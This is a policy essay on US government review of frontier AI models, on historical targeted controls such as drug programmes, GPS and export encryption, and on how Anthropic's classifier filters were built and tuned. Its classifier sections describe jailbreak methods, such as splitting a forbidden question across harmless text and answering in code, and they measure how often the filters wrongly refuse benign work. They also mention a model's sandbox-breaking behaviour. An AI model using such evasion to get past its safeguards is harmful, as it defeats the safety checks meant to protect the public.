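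All of these accounts could be literally true, because a company can agree to a request, send officials a list of customers and wait until they are satisfied without anyone issuing a formal approval. It matters more whether OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain why OpenAI agreed, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic took its models down (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

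By September companies badly wanted to be trusted partners, but applying was hard because nobody had published the requirements. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described widespread confusion about the programme. A bank or hospital that was left out could have to defend its network with an older model than its competitors had.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

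The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying three sources who spoke to Axios, reported that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. The article also reported limits on how far a developer's own employees may use a new model during the 30-day review. If the report is right, these limits could do more harm than making the public wait, because they would also slow work on the next model.

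In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A large developer could therefore start preparing for the review months before a small one knew what it involved.

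The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. News coverage up to early December shows no sign that it has released the framework, a list of trusted partners, or rules for joining.

The institutions around the framework did change. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff began reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. It needs more, since its budget of $10 million a year is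 about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

On 3 December the administration met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that had signed a separate AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments concern how companies supervise their models and don't cover how the government chooses who gets early access to them.

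### Does restricting access concentrate power?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, predicted that the gap in power between people with full models and people with filtered ones would keep growing. Someone with the full model can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better model, while everyone else gets only the answers the service allows.

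Howard also thought restricting access would make people fight for control of powerful models. People who want power but can't get the model will try to steal it, or get jobs at the companies that own it or the government departments that control it. If developers need a licence, the board that grants licences could become the most powerful group in the world, and the companies it regulates will have a strong incentive to capture it. Howard would regulate risky uses instead, such as connecting AI to medical systems or important infrastructure.

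The gap so far has been narrower than Howard expected. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a lawyer or a novelist with Fable lost almost nothing by not having Mythos. The people who lost out worked in a few restricted fields. But targeted filters do less to answer Howard's argument about building better models, because a developer's own staff can use new models before anyone else and without the public's restrictions.

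Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the danger of misuse more seriously than Howard does but still objects to leaving access in a few hands. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently make some answers worse when a customer seemed to be using the model to train a competing one. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski was troubled that the company had thought the decision was its to make. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a filter against bioweapons from a filter against competitors, especially if the company doesn't tell users when either one is working.

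Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private company. This would help reduce the concentration of expertise, though Konwinski admits it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. But it would not settle who should get access to a dangerous model. If the commons built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, its managers would have to either publish it or decide who could use it.

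The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, objects on constitutional grounds. John Coleman, its legislative counsel, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the rights to share and receive information and to speak anonymously. Coleman also complained that nobody knew what factors the administration was using. Publishing the factors would address the secrecy but not the constitutional objection. If using a model is protected speech, even a clear rule requiring people to identify themselves before using one could be unlawful.

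The main reply to all three is that giving everyone a powerful model doesn't necessarily spread power to the people they have in mind. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in Open Forum, doubts that billions of people with powerful AI would reach a stable balance in which the law-abiding majority cancels out criminals and terrorists. Even if they did, a period of severe cyberattacks could come first. Wroe points out that Mark Zuckerberg, who makes the balance-of-power case, excludes biological threats from it. Defenders have to find and fix every weakness, while an attacker may need only one. A small hospital may take months to install a fix that already exists, so having the same model as its attackers doesn't give it much power.

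Wroe also rejects the idea that the only alternative to open release is control by a government and one or two companies. Elected governments can regulate access under rules that the public can see and change. This is a good answer to Howard in principle, but the United States didn't have such a system in 2026. The Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer, who opposes AI licensing, agree on very little about regulation, but both objected to how much control the executive branch had taken. In a second article, the Center said Congress should not leave that control to any president alone.

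### What published rules would have changed

A public rule based on marginal risk would probably have prevented the Fable ban. After the ban, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak added nothing to what existing tools could do and helped with only a narrow set of tasks. An official using the scale would have had to explain why this jailbreak justified a ban. Developers shouldn't write the final version, since they would benefit from a lenient one.

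Published rules would also make it easier to tell whether the government was treating companies equally. When it banned Fable and Mythos, the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk after the company objected to military uses of AI. In July, just as OpenAI won its broad release, Altman confirmed that talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI were continuing. This doesn't prove that either decision was unfair. OpenAI had to wait too, and the government did let Anthropic's models return. But a regulator that might own part of one applicant and is in court with another needs to be able to show the reasons for its decisions.

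The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers could learn which models were best at which tasks. These risks don't justify keeping the rest of the process secret. The June order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the government could still publish the grounds for delaying a model, the deadlines and a way to appeal.

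Even the clearest rules would leave other problems. Any review takes time, and officials would still be more afraid of missing an attack than of annoying programmers. Fable's new classifier is an example. Officials had a report of the jailbreak, but the harmless requests the classifier now blocks are spread across millions of users. Rules could help with this only if they required reviewers to measure wrongful blocks too. Reviewers would also need enough staff and money to check companies' claims, which would be difficult on $10 million a year.

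These two cases occurred in one month, before the framework existed, so they are weak evidence of how approval would work after years of practice. They are better evidence that a new law could easily overlook the government's other powers to block a model. The Commerce Department stopped Fable with export controls, a power separate from the voluntary order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime, which could extend to other developers. Amodei's proposal would let an agency block a model only on listed grounds, but those limits would mean little if another department could still use export controls without giving its reasons. Unless Congress restricted that power as well, a company could meet every published requirement and still receive another letter like the one of 12 June.

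## How targeted controls have worked for drugs and other technologies

A targeted control limits a product for particular people or uses and leaves everyone else mostly alone. Governments and companies have tried such controls on medicines, pathogens, satellite signals and encryption. Some worked with little burden on legitimate users. Others burdened those users heavily, or stopped one harm but led to a worse one, because people who can't get one product often find another. Economists call this substitution, or displacement when it moves harm to another product or place instead of removing it.

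### Two drugs with one grave danger each

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in the early 1960s, went on sale in America in 1998. The FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors soon prescribed it mainly for cancer. Some AIDS patients had already been getting it through buyers' clubs, which imported drugs informally, so approval brought some unregulated use under control.

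Besides enrolling in the restricted distribution programme, a sexually active woman who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control. She also needed a negative pregnancy test in the 24 hours before starting treatment, and further tests during treatment.

*Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reviewed the records of about 124,000 patients who had enrolled by the end of 2004. About 6,000 of them were women who could become pregnant. Of these women, 72 tested positive for pregnancy, but 69 of the results were false. Two of the three who were pregnant had conceived before treatment. The third conceived during treatment, stopped taking the drug when she tested positive, and miscarried.

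The pregnancy tests gave 23 false positives for every real pregnancy, but these caused little harm because a doctor can check a doubtful result with a better test.

The review had no comparison group, so it does not show how many pregnancies the programme prevented. Preventing them was also easier because most of the patients had cancer and only 5% could become pregnant. Many users of isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, are young women, and they continued to become pregnant during the first full year of a similar programme.

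Doctors prescribe clozapine to people with schizophrenia whom other drugs haven't helped, and to some patients at risk of suicide. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Regular blood tests catch this early. Each manufacturer ran its own patient registry until 2015, when the FDA approved a shared one, according to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025). Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and a pharmacy could not dispense the drug until someone had reported the patient's blood test result.

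The blood test protected patients, but the reporting rule could hurt them, because a patient with healthy blood could lose the only drug that worked if a result went missing. Within two months of approving the shared registry, the FDA had to extend the deadlines for doctors and pharmacists to certify themselves, so that patients would not go without the drug. By 2023 it had stopped enforcing parts of the programme, and it began to re-evaluate the whole programme.

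The FDA and its partners reviewed 20 years of data to see whether the risk had changed since clozapine's approval in 1989, whether doctors now understood it, and whether they were testing patients' blood. The risk remained, and although it is greatest in the first 18 weeks of treatment, it never reaches zero. But doctors knew far more about it than in 1989, and outside advisers thought testing should continue without the compulsory reporting and training. Patients and carers told the advisers' meeting that the programme sometimes blocked access to the drug.

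The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine programme in February 2025 and formally removed it in June. The FDA (2025) still recommended the same blood tests but ended the system for enforcing them. This could harm patients if some doctors test less often now that no pharmacist checks. But the thorough review began 34 years after the drug's approval, and the FDA's announcement includes no estimate of how many patients went without clozapine in the meantime.

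### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Patients who take thalidomide or clozapine want to avoid the danger as much as the regulator does, but controls on misuse have to work against people trying to defeat them.

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the key ingredient in most methamphetamine made in small American laboratories. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states limited how much of it a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of these states also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a log. From 2006, federal rules capped purchases nationwide at 9 grams a month, as *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes. An adult taking the maximum daily dose of 240 milligrams would need about 37 days to use 9 grams, so the cap stopped few people from treating a cold. The burden on buyers came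 mostly from having to find an open pharmacy, queue and show identification.

The states brought in limits in different months, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had just done so with states that had not yet. The number of laboratories that police discovered fell by 36%, from about 14 per state each month to about 9. Production capacity fell by only about 26%, because the decline was smallest among the largest laboratories.

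Drug use did not change. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines stayed so steady that Dobkin and colleagues could rule out a change of more than about 10% in either direction. Hospital tests, which probably capture heavier users, also showed no effect, though the estimate was less precise. The price of methamphetamine barely moved from its average of $49 a gram, and its purity, if anything, rose. Arrests for selling or possessing drugs of this type also showed no clear change.

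Imports are the likely explanation. Smaller laboratories in the United States made only about a third of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and large producers in Mexico could make up the difference. From 2004 to 2006, the amount officials seized at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

Closing the small laboratories still had some benefit. They catch fire, explode and leave toxic waste behind, and they affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors. The early results were a partial success if the goal was to get the laboratories out of people's homes, but a failure if it was to have fewer people take methamphetamine.

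The partial success didn't last. Police reported over 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but more than 15,000 in 2010. The early drop overstates the laws' effect, because laboratory numbers had begun to fall before most of the laws took effect. The 36% reduction found by comparing states is a better guide. Numbers rose again mainly because producers switched to a simpler method that worked in small batches, and because groups of people each bought the legal maximum and pooled it. Several states linked their shops' records electronically, which could stop one person from buying too much. This didn't reduce the number of laboratories, because people buying as a group could each stay within the limit.

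Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Laboratory incidents fell in both states afterward, and local police attributed most of the decline to the prescription requirement. GAO couldn't determine whether consumers were better or worse off overall, partly because nobody had good data on what getting a prescription cost them.

Consumers may have lost more from the change in what was sold on open shelves. To avoid the restrictions, manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine in many cold remedies with another decongestant, phenylephrine. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study from Western Australia, cites earlier findings that phenylephrine works less well. In 2023 the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously that it doesn't work as a decongestant when swallowed at the usual dose. Americans had spent about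 $1.8 billion the year before on products containing it, though not all of that money was wasted, because many of the products also contain drugs that do work. A count of people who couldn't buy pseudoephedrine would leave out everyone who bought an ineffective decongestant instead.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. For legitimate users this control was close to perfect, because patients who swallowed their pills whole got the same pain relief as before and nobody had to enrol, show identification or wait. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%.

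Some of the people who had misused OxyContin turned to heroin. Measuring how many died as a result is difficult because the new pill replaced the old one across the whole country at once. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare, since the new pill should have had a larger effect where misuse was common. Before 2010, heroin death rates in the two groups were nearly the same and followed similar trends. They began to separate in the year after the new pill arrived, with the largest increases in the states where misuse had been highest.

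The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21% if OxyContin had not been reformulated. They found no evidence that total overdose deaths fell, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change.

They also tested several rival explanations. At about the same time, Florida closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, but leaving the state out of the analysis made little difference. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general didn't. Heroin had not become cheaper in the states with the most OxyContin misuse than in the others. In a small survey they cite, a third of 153 OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had moved to heroin.

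The evidence is not fully settled. The 21% figure describes a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin, but every actual state had some misuse. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the research on causes as limited and its findings as mixed, and cites studies that date the move to heroin before 2010. Other painkillers, such as Opana ER, were close substitutes for OxyContin, so an analysis that leaves them out may overstate OxyContin's role. Alpert and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but that rise doesn't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010.

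The longer-term results were worse. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the reformulation led illegal drug markets to grow. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths from cocaine and from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper. These results imply that the new pill increased total overdose deaths in the states where it should have helped most.

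A little arithmetic shows how a precise control can do this. Suppose it drives people away from a drug, a share s of them switch to a substitute, and the substitute is r times as deadly. The control then removes this fraction of the original harm:

1 − s × r

If 70% of them switch to something twice as deadly, 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4, so deaths among these people rise by 40%. H, the harm averted in the earlier rule for blocking a request, would then be negative, and blocking would make things worse even if no legitimate user lost anything. The problem is milder when an attacker has to switch to a weaker open-weight model, because r would usually be below 1.

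### Licences to work with dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from an American supplier of research cultures. No law prohibited him from having them. The supplier wanted assurance that he ran a laboratory, so he faxed false information on a forged letterhead, giving his home address. The vials arrived, but Harris was found out because he had telephoned to complain about the delay and made the staff suspicious by describing his experiments. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, reports that police recovered the vials unopened from his glove compartment. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

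Stephen Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, helped lead the committee that designed the government's response. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it didn't have to tell anyone. This became a problem in 2001, after letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that had the strain used in the letters, but the list it got was probably incomplete.

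Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to anyone who possessed a select agent. Each person with access now needs a security check. The law excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution. It also excludes nationals of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. By the end of 2012 the system covered more than 400 institutions and about 13,000 people.

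Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University led an analysis, published in 2010, of how biosecurity laws had affected research on anthrax and Ebola. She told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that every $1 million of funding had produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and 3 afterwards. Overall, select-agent research became roughly two to five times as expensive, according to the analysis.

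Even under the rules, more researchers published more papers on these pathogens after 2002, and more institutions worked together. The work did not become concentrated in a few large laboratories, although some had expected it to. American scientists collaborated more with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but less on the anthrax research that didn't need live, virulent bacteria. Authors also entered and left the field faster than before, which didn't happen in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium used for comparison.

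The rules probably don't account for the whole increase in cost. Funding grew quickly after the anthrax letters, and some of it would have gone into buildings and training, which lead to papers late or not at all. But the increase is so large that security and paperwork must account for part of it. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman worried that the rules could leave society more exposed to attacks and natural epidemics by delaying research on treatments and vaccines.

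Attacks with pathogens are so rare that it is much harder to say what the rules prevented. The rules would have given the supplier a reliable way to check on Harris and made it a crime for him to keep the vials. They offer less protection against people who already have access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory, was responsible for the anthrax letters, although a scientific panel later questioned how strongly the laboratory evidence pointed to him. Morse also asks whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from isolating many of the same organisms from nature.

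A list can fall behind technology too. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the pathogen rules cover only whole genomes, not other worrying sequences of synthetic DNA. The government has to review the list at least every two years, but adding another organism doesn't extend the rules to those sequences.

### A weaker version for the public

The US government made the public GPS signal less accurate because it could not vet the users. GPS receivers only pick up signals and send nothing back to the satellites, so there was no way to identify who was using them. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites added small timing errors that could throw off a civilian receiver's position by about 100 metres. Military receivers had the keys to remove these errors. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPS was one system with two levels of access, but its civilian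 version was worse for every use, not only dangerous ones.

Engineers got around the errors by using a receiver at a known location to measure how wrong the signal was and broadcast the correction to other receivers nearby. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard built a network that did this for ships, so one part of the government was paying to undo the work of another. An enemy could have used the same method. During the Gulf War of 1991, the armed forces had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the government switched off the errors to let soldiers rely on those receivers.

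In 1996 President Clinton announced that the government intended to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years, and that from 2000 the president would decide every year whether to continue. He ended the practice in May 2000. Civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight, which matters to drivers because an error of 100 metres can put a car on the wrong street. By then the military had shown that it could deny GPS in one region during a conflict without degrading it elsewhere. Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the degraded signal ever hindered an attack.

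The controls on encryption did damage for longer. In the 1990s American companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad, so that American intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. Browsers sold in America used 128-bit keys, while exported ones typically used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days by testing possible values on about 120 workstations. A criminal with similar equipment could have used the same method to read a customer's card details.

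Meanwhile, foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it. By the end of the decade, foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products. The source code of PGP, an American encryption program, left the country legally as a printed book, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. So the people whose messages the intelligence agencies most wanted to read had good alternatives, and the weak version mostly went to customers who didn't know it was weak.

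These limits were meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, but they left Americans exposed even after the government dropped most of them in 2000. Many websites continued to support the weak encryption in case an old browser asked for it. In 2015 researchers described two attacks that exploited this, called FREAK and Logjam. In FREAK, the attacker sits between a user and a website and alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The website replies with a weak key, and a bug makes the browser accept it. The attacker then breaks the key, which took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and can read or change what passes between the user and the website. About a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's.

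### When targeting worked

Four conditions seem to matter: a narrow hazard that officials can identify, few substitutes, cheap checks, and regular review of the rule.

| Control | The hazard | Ways around it | Checks | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide programme | Birth defects | Patients had little reason to look for any | Pregnancy test | Modified after three years |
| Clozapine programme | One blood disorder | Patients had little reason to look for any | Blood test and a report | Thorough review after 34 years |
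| Pseudoephedrine limits | One ingredient | Pooled purchases, imports | Identification and a log | States tightened the rules |
| New OxyContin pill | One way to misuse a pill | Heroin, other opioids | None needed | Harm became clear only later |
| Select-agent rules | Listed pathogens and toxins | Natural sources, insiders | Registration and security checks | List reviewed every two years |
| Degraded GPS | Precise positioning | Correction signals | None possible | Yearly decision from 2000 |
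| Export-grade encryption | Secret messages | Foreign products, printed code | Export licences | Ended in 2000, but traces stayed |

Seven well-known cases can't establish a general rule, and it is always easier to identify conditions for success once the results are known. But the list does include controls that the government abandoned (the clozapine programme, the degraded GPS signal and most of the encryption limits), which partly answers the objection that people judge regulation only by the rules that survived. Only the thalidomide programme looks like a clear success, though nobody knows how many injuries it prevented.

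Targeting a narrow hazard does not guarantee that a control will work. The new OxyContin pill had the most precise target in the table and possibly the worst result, because it made one drug harder to misuse without reducing anyone's dependence on opioids. Whether people switch to a substitute depends on how badly they want what the control denies them, as well as on what else they can get. The thalidomide and clozapine programmes guarded against accidents, and patients had good reason to cooperate, so these programmes are weak evidence that a similar one would stop deliberate misuse. None of the controls here that faced determined opponents was an unqualified success, though the pathogen rules may have deterred people like Harris without anyone knowing.

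When a control leads people to switch to a substitute, it matters whether the substitute is more or less harmful than the original. Methamphetamine from Mexico harmed users just as much, but making it didn't cause fires in American homes. Heroin was more dangerous than the pills it replaced. A regulator who expects people to switch can still favour a control if the substitute avoids some of the harm, as it did with methamphetamine, and the burden on legitimate users isn't too great.

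Checks work best when they measure the danger itself, as a pregnancy test does. A driving licence at the pharmacy counter shows who is buying cold medicine but not why, so ten buyers with valid identification could get around the purchase limit. Finding out a person's purpose takes more work, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people need checking. A security check that takes weeks may be reasonable for 13,000 scientists who handle dangerous pathogens, but not for everyone who buys cold medicine.

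Reviewers also have to ask the right question. The law requires the government to reconsider which pathogens belong on the select-agent list, but a scientist whose research now costs several times as much needs someone to reconsider the paperwork too. For clozapine, the FDA eventually separated the useful blood test from the registry that enforced it. The GPS policy was better designed. Starting in 2000, the president had to decide each year whether to keep degrading the signal, and the degradation ended that first year. After the encryption limits were repealed, someone still had to remove the weak keys from the software, but nobody was responsible for doing so for 15 years.

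## Automatic filters on dangerous requests

An AI developer can revise a filter in weeks, much faster than the FDA revised the clozapine programme. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic tightened the filters on its Claude Fable models once and loosened them three times. Each time it loosened them, it said how many fewer requests they would block. On their own, these figures don't show whether the filters improved, because a filter can block fewer requests without getting better at recognising dangerous ones.

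### From written rules to a working filter

Building a classifier starts with writing a set of rules in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a constitution for chemical weapons. It lists topics such as high-school chemistry and common medications as harmless, and topics such as purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. The harmless list is essential because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry is likely to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

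Next, a language model not trained to refuse writes examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers. Software translates the examples, rewords them and adds known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. The researchers then train a second language model on the labelled examples to score how likely a new request is to be harmful. Sharma's team used two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

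The developer still has to choose the score at which the filter acts. Anthropic deliberately sets this low to create its safety margin of probably harmless requests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a security professional breaks into a system with its owner's permission.
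- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other available models can also find.
- Benign work includes debugging, installing security updates and responding to an attack.

Fable 5's filters were meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also blocked "a large fraction" of low-risk requests, which didn't worry Anthropic much, because these requests make up much of the safety margin.

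The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly more past a filter than it would normally allow, and if the margin is wide, that extra material is probably harmless. Anthropic puts the Amazon jailbreak that led to the export directive in this category. A narrower margin would block fewer honest requests by mistake, but the same jailbreak could then reach riskier material.

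### Sending the request to an older model

At launch, flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps went to Claude Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, so biologists lost less when the filter still blocked their requests. Programmers who use Fable through the API get a refusal for flagged requests unless they set up the fallback themselves.

Outside testers have measured how much performance a fallback model preserves. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. It scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, therefore supplied about 38 percentage points of the score, and a student with questions like these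 would have lost very little.

The loss was larger on longer work. Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of its many-step tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks succeeded about three-quarters as often, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. That is close to the 80% of value that a fallback kept in the earlier worked example.

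The switch could also happen halfway through a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log rather than in the answer, so a user might keep building on the older model's work without noticing.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of these filters in a contest with about 183 active participants, who tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours. But the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a paid product.

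An improved version covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.7%. The researchers had written a much longer list of harmless topics, created more varied training examples and reset the thresholds. The new version also stopped more of the attacks from the contest, so it was probably better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. However, the participants had designed those attacks against the old version and never tried to break the new one.

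The paper's headline figures come from a narrower filter that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Part of the drop from 44% to 0.38% therefore came from the filter's narrower scope. The filter increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts that were not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

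Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to answer in a code that looked innocent to a filter reading only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run.

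To save money, Anthropic put a low-cost check called a probe in front of the full classifier. The probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so running it costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier and let the rest through. OpenAI also uses a low-cost first check, but its check looks for a subject, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

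The final system cost about 3.5% as much to run as the older design. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

The reduction in refusals is less impressive. The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

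The final system probably resists attacks better too, though the evidence is weak. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate they would have found about four, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Disguising requests to get past the filters also makes the model perform worse. Two such disguises cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74% to 49% and 32%.

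### Claude Fable from June to November

These low refusal rates came from filters that covered a short list of weapons topics. Anthropic thought Fable 5 needed much broader filters because it could do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than software built for studying proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also worried about well-funded attackers, whose questions can look like ordinary research.

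In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It still launched Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic also reported that the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which is possible because most people use Fable for other things. Fable refused Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions nearly 100% of the time.

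| Date in 2026 | Change | Result according to Anthropic | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with very broad filters | Filters fire in under 5% of sessions | Average over all sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cyber filter | Over 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique fail, but more harmless coding requests trigger the filter | One jailbreak |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Tests across Anthropic's products |
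| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with revised cyber filters | About 60% fewer cyber interventions | Average per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Early tests in three products |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) mentions the same 85% reduction in its report on Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the figure almost certainly refers to the August improvement.

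Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If there were no other kinds of block, an overall drop of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

Many security professionals and biologists will have noticed little improvement, because Fable 5.2's filters still block requests for help with penetration testing, exploit writing and most research biology. Those who need this help have to apply for access to Mythos or use an older model.

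### Three ways to block fewer requests

A filter may block fewer requests because it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because the developer has narrowed the safety margin, or because the developer has decided to allow something it used to forbid. Only the first change helps honest users without reducing safety.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and misses 1% of harmful ones. An update then cuts the wrongful flags to 1%. If the filter still misses only 1% of harmful requests, it has become more accurate. If it now misses 4%, the developer may have just made it less sensitive. Someone who sees only the fall in wrongful flags can't tell which happened.

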